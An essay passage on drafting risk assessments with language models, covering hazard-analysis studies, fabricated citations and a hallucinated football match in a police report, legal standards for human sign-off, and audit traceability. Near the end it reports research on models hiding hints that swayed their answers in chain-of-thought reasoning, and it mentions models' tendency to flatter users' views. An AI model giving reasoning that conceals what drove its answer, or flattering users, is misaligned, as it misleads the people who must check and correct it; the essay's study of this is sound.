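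Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for FMEA tables in November 2023, when the technology was much weaker. Thirteen product safety professionals completed 24 reviews of the tables, which covered products such as hammers and fire extinguishers. In 79% of the reviews, they rated the completeness of the list of failures as good or better. In about 70%, they rated the likelihood scores as poor or fair. One reviewer wrote that it was not clear "what data informs the numbers". The scores were presumably based only on what the model had learned in training about products of that kind.

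The same weakness appears in newer work on cybersecurity. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compares five models with senior and specialist security professionals on 18 questions. The models' ratings followed broadly similar trends to the experts' but were consistently lower, which the paper calls systematic underestimation. The experts could instead be overrating the dangers they work against. If the experts are right, the models could still help a company decide what to examine first, but it would be unwise to rely on them for the final ratings.

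The error does not always go in the same direction, so a company can't fix it by adding a point to every score. Some of Collier and colleagues' reviewers complained that ChatGPT overstated how severe and common failures were. A company could instead have specialists rate a sample of its own risks without seeing the model's scores, then compare the two sets before using the model on the rest. If it has accident records or test results, it should give them to the model, which would otherwise have to guess, as an expert would.

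### Controls that could go anywhere

When a model suggests controls, it draws mainly on general advice, and an instruction is the easiest control to recommend without seeing the site. Lee and colleagues found that the models' HAZOP safeguards leaned heavily towards procedures. A procedure might tell an operator to check a pressure gauge, whereas an engineered safeguard such as a relief valve works even if the operator forgets. An assessment that recommends procedures without first considering other controls makes the same mistake as the home carers' employer in *Kennedy*.

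The bias seems to depend on the task. Collier and colleagues sorted 114 measures that ChatGPT had proposed for consumer products and found that 63 would remove the hazard through design, 17 would guard against it and 34 relied on warnings or training. Redesign is easy to suggest for a product in general, because nobody has to shut down a plant to do it. But some of the ideas were absurd, such as building eye protection into a hammer and providing fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers. A control has to be practicable as well as high in the order of precautions, and judging practicability requires some knowledge of costs and of how people use the product.

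In the Italian comparison, the tool's health monitoring plans also lacked some tests that the physician included. These were alcohol tests for electricians and construction workers, who work more than two metres above the ground, and drug tests for heavy vehicle drivers and warehouse workers. Vella and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each side interpreted the regulations and the exposure on site, and say that nothing clinically relevant was missing. That seems generous, because an employer who adopted the tool's plan would not have tested its drivers for drugs, which the physician considered necessary.

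In 40 evaluations, experts also gave *LM-DSB*'s bulletins an average of 4.10 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 3.50 for actionability, the lowest of the four scores. "Ensure adequate ventilation" is accurate advice for almost any trench, but a foreman needs to know which heater to move and who will test the air.

### Whether records and extra steps help

Many drafting tools use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. This can improve a draft. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) reviews an earlier system that retrieved material from more than 64,000 accident cases before writing safety guidance. Experts found its guidance more accurate and relevant than that of standard GPT models.

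A model can learn how trenches collapse from accident cases at other sites, but it needs the employer's own records to know how deep a particular trench is. This is one reason the Italian results are encouraging. However, Vella and colleagues did not run the tool without the documents, so it is unclear how much of the 93% agreement was due to them. Retrieving information also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, as the carbon monoxide case shows.

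Splitting the work into steps makes a draft easier to check. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, criticises single prompts because their outputs are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. It describes a tool that works in stages, uses retrieval and pauses for a person to check the result. This would at least let an engineer correct a wrong assumption before the model writes fifty rows based on it. The evidence that staged workflows save time is stronger than the evidence that they reduce errors.

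Companies can also use more than one model. Collier and colleagues gave the same prompts to ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and each model suggested some useful failure modes that the others missed. Combining the lists restores some of the variety that human reviewers bring, but someone still has to remove the bad suggestions. Collier and colleagues found it very laborious to merge the lists by hand, though a current model could do much of that work.

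### The match that never took place

A model can also invent the evidence for an assessment. A false reference with a plausible author, title and date can be as probable to the model as a real one. A search tool reduces this problem by giving the model real sources, but does not eliminate it, as West Midlands Police discovered.

On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, decided that Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters should not attend their team's November football match at Aston Villa. The police had assessed the risk and recommended this. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider.

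The written report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. According to evidence to Parliament quoted by the website Commsrisk, West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day and have never played Maccabi. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, reports that an interviewee from the force traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

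The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the report that included it came eight days later. But according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a police commander's letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. The Amsterdam disorder was the "tipping point" in the force's decision to recommend a ban, so these claims mattered far more than the invented match in London.

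Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report. For example, it said 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told his inspectors the number was 1,200. It also said Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police described an incident in which other people threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal. It is not clear how many of these errors came from Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the figure of 5,000 a "professional assumption", which suggests a human source. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. An officer who already expects trouble from supporters has little reason to question a search result that fits that expectation.

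The force's intelligence staff should have caught the invented match, but not all the material in the report went through them, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. An officer who believed the match had taken place would normally have asked the Metropolitan Police how the visiting supporters had behaved in London, and would have learned at once that there had been no match. Senior officers approved the report anyway. The Home Affairs Committee also criticised the Safety Advisory Group for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

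Guildford then gave Parliament the wrong explanation twice. In December 2025 he denied the reference came from an AI search, and in January 2026 he said the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, which staff had used without authorisation, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He stepped down that month, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

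In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member found inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. It said the report of 24 October underpinned the ban, but the ban came first, so the report can only have supported the decision to keep it in place.

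### Deloitte's citations

The Australian government had a similar problem with a report meant to provide assurance. In December 2024 its employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which uses an IT system to automate penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policy. It delivered its final report in July 2025.

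The report cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025) in Fortune. Academics raised concerns, and on 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four sources. Two were listed as books by the same legal scholar, published by the same press in the same year.

Deloitte (2025) told the finance department in a letter that, near the end of the project, its team had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team had given the model the full list of sources, yet some of the citations it returned were wrong. Deloitte's internal tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. A current model with a search tool could at least check whether a book exists. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer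 code, but Deloitte did not mention a similar agreement about the citations.

Deloitte's reviewers should have caught the errors. The firm had trained its staff to check AI output against the source material, and it said in the letter that a review had corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later Deloitte (2025) apologised to the employment department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two statements can both be true if somebody reviewed the output but not in the way the firm required. Looking up each title in a library catalogue would have raised doubts about the missing books.

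Deloitte corrected the report and repaid part of its fee. The refund was A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release from the Greens, an Australian political party, which cites the finance department's evidence to a Senate hearing. The department also told the hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media.

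A false citation prevents a reader from checking the finding it supports, even if the finding is true. Formatting citations also sounds like one of the safest tasks to give a model. Deloitte says AI did not write most of its report, and the West Midlands Police report appears to have been written by people and to have included AI search results. A rule against "wholly or predominantly" automated assessments, which the Molly Rose Foundation and others wanted from Ofcom, would therefore probably not have covered either document.

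### What clumsy writing used to reveal

Reviewers rarely have time to check every line of an assessment, so they look for signs of trouble. A vague paragraph in an otherwise detailed document suggests that the writer didn't understand that part of the work. So do terms that change meaning halfway through, a table with empty cells or another company's name left over from a template. These signs were useful because people usually find it hard to write two clear pages about a machine they haven't examined.

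A language model can write as smoothly about a machine it has no information on as about one whose maintenance records it has just read. Collier and colleagues called even ChatGPT 3.5 "eloquent", although their experts thought little of its scores. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* warns that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to trust unsafe output.

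Detail has also become a weaker sign that someone checked a claim. The sentence about West Ham gave an opponent, a competition and an exact date. Before language models, a reader could reasonably assume that somebody had looked up a match described so precisely, since few people would invent a football fixture in a police report. A vaguer claim, such as "Maccabi may have played in London recently", would have been more likely to make someone check.

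Clumsy writing was never a reliable sign of a poor risk assessment, because a supervisor who knew every fault in a machine might describe them badly or in a second language. A model can help that supervisor by turning rough notes into an assessment that managers will read. The notes are still worth keeping, because "hinge going, Dave nearly came off it Tuesday" is better evidence that somebody looked at the ladder than the model's tidy paragraph.

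## Human sign-off: when approval counts

Senior officers at West Midlands Police approved a report that cited a football match that never took place, and Deloitte's reviewers passed citations to books that do not exist. A signature on such a document can mean that the signer wrote it, read it, checked it against the evidence or merely agreed to take the blame for it. Which of these it means matters a great deal when a language model wrote the draft, because the approver may be the only person who has thought about the risks. With a colleague's draft, the approver could usually assume that the colleague had looked into the facts.

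Platforms that named no responsible person in their first records for Ofcom can easily add a name, but it is harder to tell whether that person considered anything. English courts have dealt with that question in equality law cases since 2008.

### What judges look for behind a decision

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between different groups. Officials usually write an equality impact assessment, and a minister or a group of councillors then makes the decision. The person who approves a machine-drafted risk assessment is in a similar position, because they did not write the text and there is little record of their own thinking.

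Equally Ours' *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* explains that the main principles come from a case about the proposed closure of an accessible local post office, which concerned an earlier version of the duty. Lord Justice Aikens held in *Brown* that decision-makers must fulfil the duty before and at the time they consider a policy, "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", and that they cannot delegate it. He added that keeping records is good practice. Three years later, a judge applied the same idea to cuts by two county councils. According to New Law Journal's *Public sector* (2011), the question was whether the people responsible for the decisions had carried out the duty in substance, rather than whether anyone had produced a document called an equality impact assessment.

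In *Bracking* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed a decision by the Minister for Disabled People to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped about 18,000 severely disabled people pay for support to live independently. It did so because there was no evidence that she had consciously considered her duties under the Act. Two of the three judges also held that her officials had not given her an adequate picture of what closure would do to the people who relied on the fund. Lord Justice Elias disagreed on that point. He called the officials' analysis "somewhat anodyne", but he was willing to infer that the minister understood the consequences, because of her job and her meetings with the groups affected.

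In *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, Elias thought the minister knew things that were not in the file, as experienced managers often do, but the majority would not assume it. Lord Justice McCombe said that the case for the minister depended too much on inference and too little on hard evidence. He also warned officials against telling a minister what they think the minister wants to hear, and said they must be "rigorous in both enquiring and reporting". His warning is sensible for language models too, since they tend to go along with whatever view the user has expressed.

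In *Hunt, R (on the application of) v North Somerset Council* (2013), the Court of Appeal considered a council's decision to cut £364,793 from its youth services budget. The councillors had received a summary of the equality impact assessments and been told where to find the full versions. The judges said they would presume that councillors had read the papers sent to them and any other document they had been told was required reading. But nobody had told these councillors to read the full assessments, and the summary left out the possibility that the cut would affect some minorities among young people more than others. The council had therefore breached its duty. One councillor had read everything, but equality was part of his job, so the judges did not infer that his colleagues had read everything too.

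A new minister then decided again to close the Independent Living Fund, and some of its users went back to court. The government's lawyers argued that a minister need only reasonably believe that he had sufficient information. In *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2014), Mrs Justice Andrews of the High Court rejected that argument, although she dismissed the users' claim. A decision-maker who was not properly informed cannot rely on a reasonable belief that he was. An approver who trusted a fluent draft could easily hold such a belief.

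The courts do not demand perfection. Andrews repeated earlier judges' warnings that a court should not micro-manage, that decision-makers need not investigate every possibility "ad infinitum", and that equality assessments are not a drafting competition. But in a 2011 case summarised by Legal Action Group, a legal charity, Birmingham City Council breached the duty by considering the likely impact of restricting care services only in general terms, without a real assessment of the practical effect. A draft made from general knowledge would have the same defect.

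The duty falls on whoever actually makes the decision. In the Court of Appeal's *YVR, R (on the application of) v Birmingham City Council* (2025), a severely disabled man argued that the council's cabinet should have considered its policy on charging for care. Lord Justice Males held that the first step is to ask, as a question of fact, who made the decision. Two senior officers had made it under powers given to them by the council's constitution, so they, not the cabinet, had to consider its effect on disabled people. If a director signs every assessment that a coordinator forwards, the coordinator may be the one who actually made the decision. If the coordinator only forwards what the software produces, it may be hard to find anyone who made a decision.

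### How far this applies to private companies

Section 149 covers public authorities and anyone else who exercises public functions, so a council or police force that uses a model to write its equality assessments has to meet these standards directly. The standards do not apply directly to a warehouse company assessing its forklifts, and no court appears to have applied the equality cases to a private company's risk assessment.

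Equality duty cases should be applied to workplace risk assessments with caution, because the duty concerns the process of deciding. If a minister gives proper consideration to disabled people's needs, a court cannot interfere merely because it would have given those needs more weight. The workplace cases are largely about content, so an employer can think hard about a hazard and still fail by missing a control. Careful sign-off therefore cannot make a bad assessment adequate, though the lack of it may be a reason to doubt an assessment that looks good.

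The duties of private companies also belong to the organisation rather than to one decision-maker. A company can give the work to a consultant but, as *Uren* showed, it remains liable and has to satisfy itself that the consultant was thorough. That is easier with a human consultant than with a model, because the company can check the consultant's qualifications, ask which parts of the site they inspected and sue them if they were careless. A model has no professional registration to lose, and it may describe an inspection that nobody carried out. Companies should therefore check a model's draft more thoroughly than a good consultant's.

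Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, prosecutors can also charge a director personally if the company's offence happened with the director's consent or connivance, or through their neglect. A signature can be evidence against the signer. If a director approved a draft that described a missing machine guard and didn't ask for a new guard, they will find it hard to claim they didn't know it was missing.

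Some of the reasoning in the equality cases is still useful for judging any sign-off. It considers what the approver knew when they signed and whether the papers in front of them contained the facts that mattered. An honest belief that somebody had checked does not make up for missing knowledge or facts. Lawyers have begun to face the same attitude. Those who filed invented citations in the early AI cases often said they were "unaware" that the software could make things up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) says that ethics guidance from US bar associations has substantially weakened that defence since 2024, because it tells lawyers to understand what these tools can and cannot do before using them for clients.

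### A qualified team or a named approver

In the United States, by contrast, a federal workplace safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(e), covers plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. The employer must have a team carry out a "process hazard analysis", for which HAZOP is one permitted method. The team must have expertise in engineering and in process operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience and knowledge of the particular process, and one must know the method of analysis. A team with the same qualifications must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. The employer must deal promptly with the team's recommendations and document what it did about them.

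Ofcom asks platforms to name the people behind an assessment, but it doesn't ask whether any of them knows about grooming or fraud. British employers need a competent person, but the regulations don't require this person to take part in each assessment. The American rule is stricter because it requires people with particular kinds of knowledge to take part while the team is still working out what could go wrong.

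A model can still help such a team by proposing deviations or filling in the worksheet. But the rule requires the team to perform the analysis, not just sign a finished worksheet. Most of the models' accident scenarios in Lee and colleagues' HAZOP experiment were invalid, and an operator who has worked with a valve for ten years is more likely to notice such a mistake than a manager who hasn't.

Whether approval counts also depends on how the software works. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for STPA, the method that looks for unsafe control actions. In the tool's interactive mode, an engineer can review, add or revise items after every step, and so can correct a mistaken hazard before the tool derives constraints from it. Its batch mode runs the same analysis unattended. Both modes can produce a report in the same format, so a reader would need another record to know which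 one the company used.

A team review can also be a formality. Five qualified people who spend an hour scrolling through 200 generated rows have probably not performed an analysis. Requiring a team takes several specialists away from their work, often for days. That would be out of proportion for a café or a small internet forum, where one named person who knows the place well may be enough.

### How many errors reviewers catch

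The case for sign-off depends on people finding the mistakes in a draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors do this. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

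On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 13 and 15 doctors missed each faulty draft, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

These results fit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, but they don't prove it. Every doctor reviewed AI drafts, so nobody knows how many errors they would have caught in replies written by a colleague. The task was also a simulation, which may have made the doctors less careful than they would be with a real patient. And doctors handle these short replies between other jobs, whereas a safety manager may set aside an afternoon for a risk assessment.

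Other differences make a risk assessment harder to review. It is much longer, and many of its errors concern a place the reviewer may not have visited. Four faulty drafts in 18 is also a high rate, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. A model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore leave its reviewers less alert to those that remain. The miss rate probably doesn't transfer to safety work, but there is little reason to think that a professional qualification alone keeps a reviewer from missing errors in a plausible draft.

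Human checking can work very well in some conditions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research in which it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking probably worked because speech recognition transcribes what a person said, so there is a right answer to compare the text with. A supervisor who has just inspected a site can check the model's tidied version of their own notes in much the same way, but a director who has never seen the site has nothing to compare the draft with.

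The same review warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) goes further, arguing that a lawyer can look up the citations in a model's draft but can find a case the model left out only by doing the research again, because nothing in the draft points to it. It concludes that "Review of the output cannot discharge the duty, even in principle." That is right about a reviewer who has only the draft, but slightly too strong in general, because a lawyer who already knows the missing case will notice its absence. In risk assessment the missing items are often the dangerous ones, like the diesel heater's fumes in the trench.

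### What signatures have achieved in court

Legal practice is a large-scale test of whether personal responsibility makes people check what they sign. Lawyers sign what they file, owe duties to the court, and can be fined by judges. Even so, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations. The number was growing each year, despite predictions that sanctions and better models would reduce it. Some of these filings came from people representing themselves, and the total can't be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out lawyers who used AI and caught its mistakes. But it is strong evidence that signing under threat of punishment does not reliably make people check, even when checking means typing a case name into a database.

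Reviewers may check AI output more often after finding a fabrication in it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India, and those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified AI output more often. These habits were self-reported, and careful students may simply be more likely to discover a fabrication, so the survey doesn't establish that the experience changed anyone's behaviour.

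Reviewers' beliefs about a tool's accuracy also affect how carefully they check its work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked draft briefs, 30% of which were wrong. When the reviewers knew the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. False confidence saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the experiment counted each escaped error as 600 minutes lost, which averaged 135 minutes per draft.

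The reviewers in this experiment appear to have been language models, so the experiment is not evidence about human psychology. The same reasoning still applies to people, who will check less and let more errors through if they overrate the drafter. An unsupported accuracy figure, like the one a firm gave in HSE's research, may therefore do more harm than no figure if the managers checking the assessment believe it.

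### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose a draft contains five errors and a reviewer has a 0.6 chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. On average the reviewer will find three and miss two. This reviewer is fairly good, and is nearly twice as likely to catch each error as the doctors were.

With a second reviewer who is just as good and works independently, an error survives only if both miss it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Each error therefore has a 0.84 chance of being caught, and the pair has a 0.84⁵, or about 42%, chance of catching all five. That is a large improvement, but the document will still probably go out with at least one mistake.

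| Chance of catching each of five errors | One reviewer catches all five | Two independent reviewers catch all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-third, the doctors' average | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 41.8% |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 95.1% |
| 0.9 for three errors, 0.15 for the other two | 1.6% | 7.5% |

The last row has the same average as the second, 0.6, and neither reviewer influences the other. But the second reviewer adds far less here, because both are good at finding the easy errors and usually miss the hard ones. Real drafts are probably more like this, since a wrong date is easy to notice but a hazard missing from the text is hard for anyone to spot.

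Reviewers also influence each other. A reviewer may read a document less carefully if they know that a colleague has already checked it or will check it later. Two reviewers also read the same draft, so its headings suggest the same questions to both. They often have the same training, and possibly neither has visited the site.

Using a language model as the second reviewer would save money, but it may favour the way models write. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared human and AI-written literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an AI judge scored them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, on the Elo scale used in chess. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked legal exam answers that other models had written. It gave much the same scores for style as the human examiners, but largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses they had found. These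 judges are no longer the best models available, and neither experiment concerned safety, but the results are still a good reason to test an AI reviewer against experts before counting it as the second reviewer.

Models are more promising for narrow checks with a definite answer, such as whether a cited document exists. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score was only 55.0%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A person would have to sort through the warnings, but that is much less work than checking every citation.

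### Accountability instead of review

Some financial regulators have begun to doubt that a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what an AI system does, is much of a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

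Making a senior manager answerable for the whole system has clear advantages over having someone approve each output. If a system produces thousands of outputs a day, a person who clicks "approve" on each one adds delay and very little scrutiny. An answerable manager has a reason to pay for testing, limit where staff use the system and switch it off when it fails. This also avoids unfairly blaming a junior employee for an error they had thirty seconds to find.

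But accountability mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong, and the court filings show that people who are plainly accountable still fail to check. Someone also has to explain what the accountable person should have done. In October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Rundle (2026) argued in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. If managers can't tell what reasonable oversight looks like, they may protect themselves by collecting more signatures.

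Whether people should read every assessment or only some depends on volume. An employer may have a few dozen risk assessments, and a platform may revise its statutory assessment once or twice a year. Somebody can read those properly, and the consequences of a mistake justify the time. Meta's internal review covers a stream of product changes, so it is more reasonable for people to examine the risky cases and a sample of the rest.

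A company that wants to drop human review for some category of work should first have evidence that it is safe to do so. Under a rule of thumb from *Counting the Bandages*, the company needs about 3/*q* audits in a row on that kind of task without finding an error, where *q* is the highest error rate at which skipping review would be acceptable. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row would be (1 − *q*) to the power *n*, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*q*. For a tolerable rate of one wrong clearance in 100, that means about 300 clean audits. The audits have to be good enough to find errors, which takes expert reviewers and more than a few minutes per audit.

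### Giving approvers something to check against

Reviewers need knowledge that didn't come from the draft, and the simplest way to get it is to list the hazards they expect before opening the document. This takes perhaps twenty minutes for a small site. It is the most direct remedy for omissions, because a hazard that is on the list but missing from the draft is easy to spot. The list is much less useful if they read the draft first, since people find it hard to come up with their own hazards once they have seen a list that looks complete.

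The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both lists missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose the reviewer lists 12 hazards, the model lists 15, and 9 appear on both. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 12 × 15 ÷ 9, or 20. Together they contain 18 different hazards, so about two may still be missing. The true number is probably higher, because people and models both tend to think of the well-known hazards. A large overlap can therefore make the lists look more complete than they are. If the overlap is small, somebody should clearly keep looking.

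An approver can learn things from visiting the site that they can't learn from reading. They don't have to verify every line. They can choose a few statements that would matter if they were wrong, such as "all ladders inspected monthly", then look at the ladders and ask the people who use them. For a platform, they can open a test account or report a harmful post and see what happens. If two of five statements are false, the approver should send the whole draft back instead of correcting those two.

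Organisations can measure how well their reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts, much as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. The results replace the guessed 0.6 in the arithmetic with an estimate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an estimated rate of 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted defects can overstate detection. People tend to plant errors that are clearly wrong, so some tests should delete a real hazard instead. Somebody must keep a list of the changes and reverse them all, because a planted error that reaches the final assessment is a real danger.

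It may help to remove reassuring statements from the draft before review, such as a claim that the model has verified everything against official guidance. *Counting the Bandages* cites an experiment on AI code review in which redacting this kind of misleading information restored detection of problems, but warning the reviewer about it did not. The reviewers were models, and humans may respond differently, but deleting such statements has no downside.

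Records of time are useful mainly for showing that a review cannot have happened. The adviser who had only Friday afternoon to check forty assessments could spend about six minutes on each. A long recorded time is weaker evidence that a review did happen, since a document can stay open while nobody is reading it. Software can also record what people do with drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to study 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies available to them. These professionals clearly didn't accept every draft, but the study didn't measure how many errors they caught.

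Many people who approve risk assessments cannot easily ignore a draft. An adviser who refuses to sign the day before a launch needs the power to delay it and a manager who will support the decision. The equality cases are a poor guide here. In *YVR*, the two officers had the authority to keep the charging policy but not to replace it with a more expensive one, and the Court of Appeal treated that as irrelevant. That may work for a council, where officers can refer the matter to the cabinet, but a safety adviser has no real decision to make if they can approve a scaffold without being able to stop people climbing it.

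An approver who has never rejected a draft may have seen only good ones, but the company should check by planting errors in some drafts. It should also ask the approver to write a sentence or two about what they did, such as "Visited the depot on 3 March, listed hazards before reading, added the loading ramp, raised the ladder rating after talking to two drivers." Someone who has done the work can write that in a minute, and anyone who doubts it can ask the drivers.

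## Tracing each conclusion back to its reasons

An assessment is traceable if an outsider can follow each conclusion back to the evidence and judgement behind it. For example, an approver might note that they raised a ladder's risk rating after talking to two drivers. This is easy to check while the drivers still work at the depot. If an inspector arrives three years later, the drivers and the approver may all have left, and the inspector will have to rely on the record alone to understand the rating.

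### A reader with no connection to the work

Financial auditors have a test of traceability in International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230), which covers the file they keep on each audit. Under the Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the auditors did, what they found and which significant judgements they made in reaching their conclusions.

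This imagined reader has practical auditing experience and a reasonable understanding of the client's industry. The equivalent reader of a platform's grooming assessment would be a child-safety specialist from another company. The platform would have to explain to this specialist how it arrived at its rating, but not what grooming is.

Auditors must also record who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and identify the items they tested precisely enough for someone else to find them. One example in the standard is a sample of every 125th shipping report, starting with number 12345. A platform that wrote "we reviewed a sample of user reports" would fail this requirement. "Every 50th grooming report received from January to March, starting with the seventh" would let someone else find the same reports. An oral explanation can clarify what is in the file but is not adequate support on its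 own.

If auditors find information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter, they must record how they dealt with it. This is probably the most useful rule to borrow for machine drafting, since a model asked to support a rating may leave out evidence against it.

ISA 230 does not apply to employers' or platforms' risk assessments. The closest rule in the DSA is Article 34(3). The text published by the Council of the European Union requires very large platforms to keep the "supporting documents" of each assessment for at least three years and give them to the Commission or their national regulator on request. The article doesn't define supporting documents or require that an outsider be able to understand them. A platform could arguably comply by keeping 40,000 files without recording which of them supports which conclusion, but nobody could then trace the conclusions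 back to their reasons. The UK's Online Safety Act is closer to ISA 230 because it requires an easily understood record.

Official bodies have trouble with traceability too. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* criticises the EU Board's first report on systemic risks for having no clear mapping in how it uses and documents its sources.

Companies can also change a record later. Open Terms Archive, which tracks the risk assessment reports that platforms publish under the DSA, says there is no way to verify changes to a published report and that earlier versions are not public. The auditing standard ISA 230 restricts such changes. Irish auditors have 60 days after their report to assemble the audit file. After that, they must not delete anything until the retention period ends, and anyone who adds or changes something must record the reason, the date and who did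 it.

### Causes, explanations and justifications

Suppose a model drafts an assessment that rates the risk of grooming as low, and an inspector asks for the reasoning. That word could mean any of three things:

- The *causes* are whatever in the prompt, the sources and the model's training led it to produce "low" instead of "medium". Perhaps the prompt included last year's assessment, which also had "low".
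- The *explanation* is the text the model produces about its answer, either while working towards it or when someone asks afterwards.
- The *justification* is the set of reasons and evidence that the organisation adopts as its own and is prepared to defend.

A person's stated reasons for a rating can also differ from what caused it. A tired manager may copy last year's rating and think up reasons later. But a colleague can question the manager, who may remember and admit what happened. Asking a model why it chose a rating produces more text, and researchers have spent several years testing how well that text matches what caused the rating.

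### How often stated reasons match the causes

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether these steps show what influenced the answer, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced the answer, and the researchers check the chain of thought for any mention of that influence.

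Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

The models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged the hint only 35.5% of the time when told they had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation, and 53.9% of the time when given a Stanford professor's opinion. Both hints have close equivalents in risk assessment, where a prompt often includes last year's ratings and may mention that the head of product thinks the risk is low.

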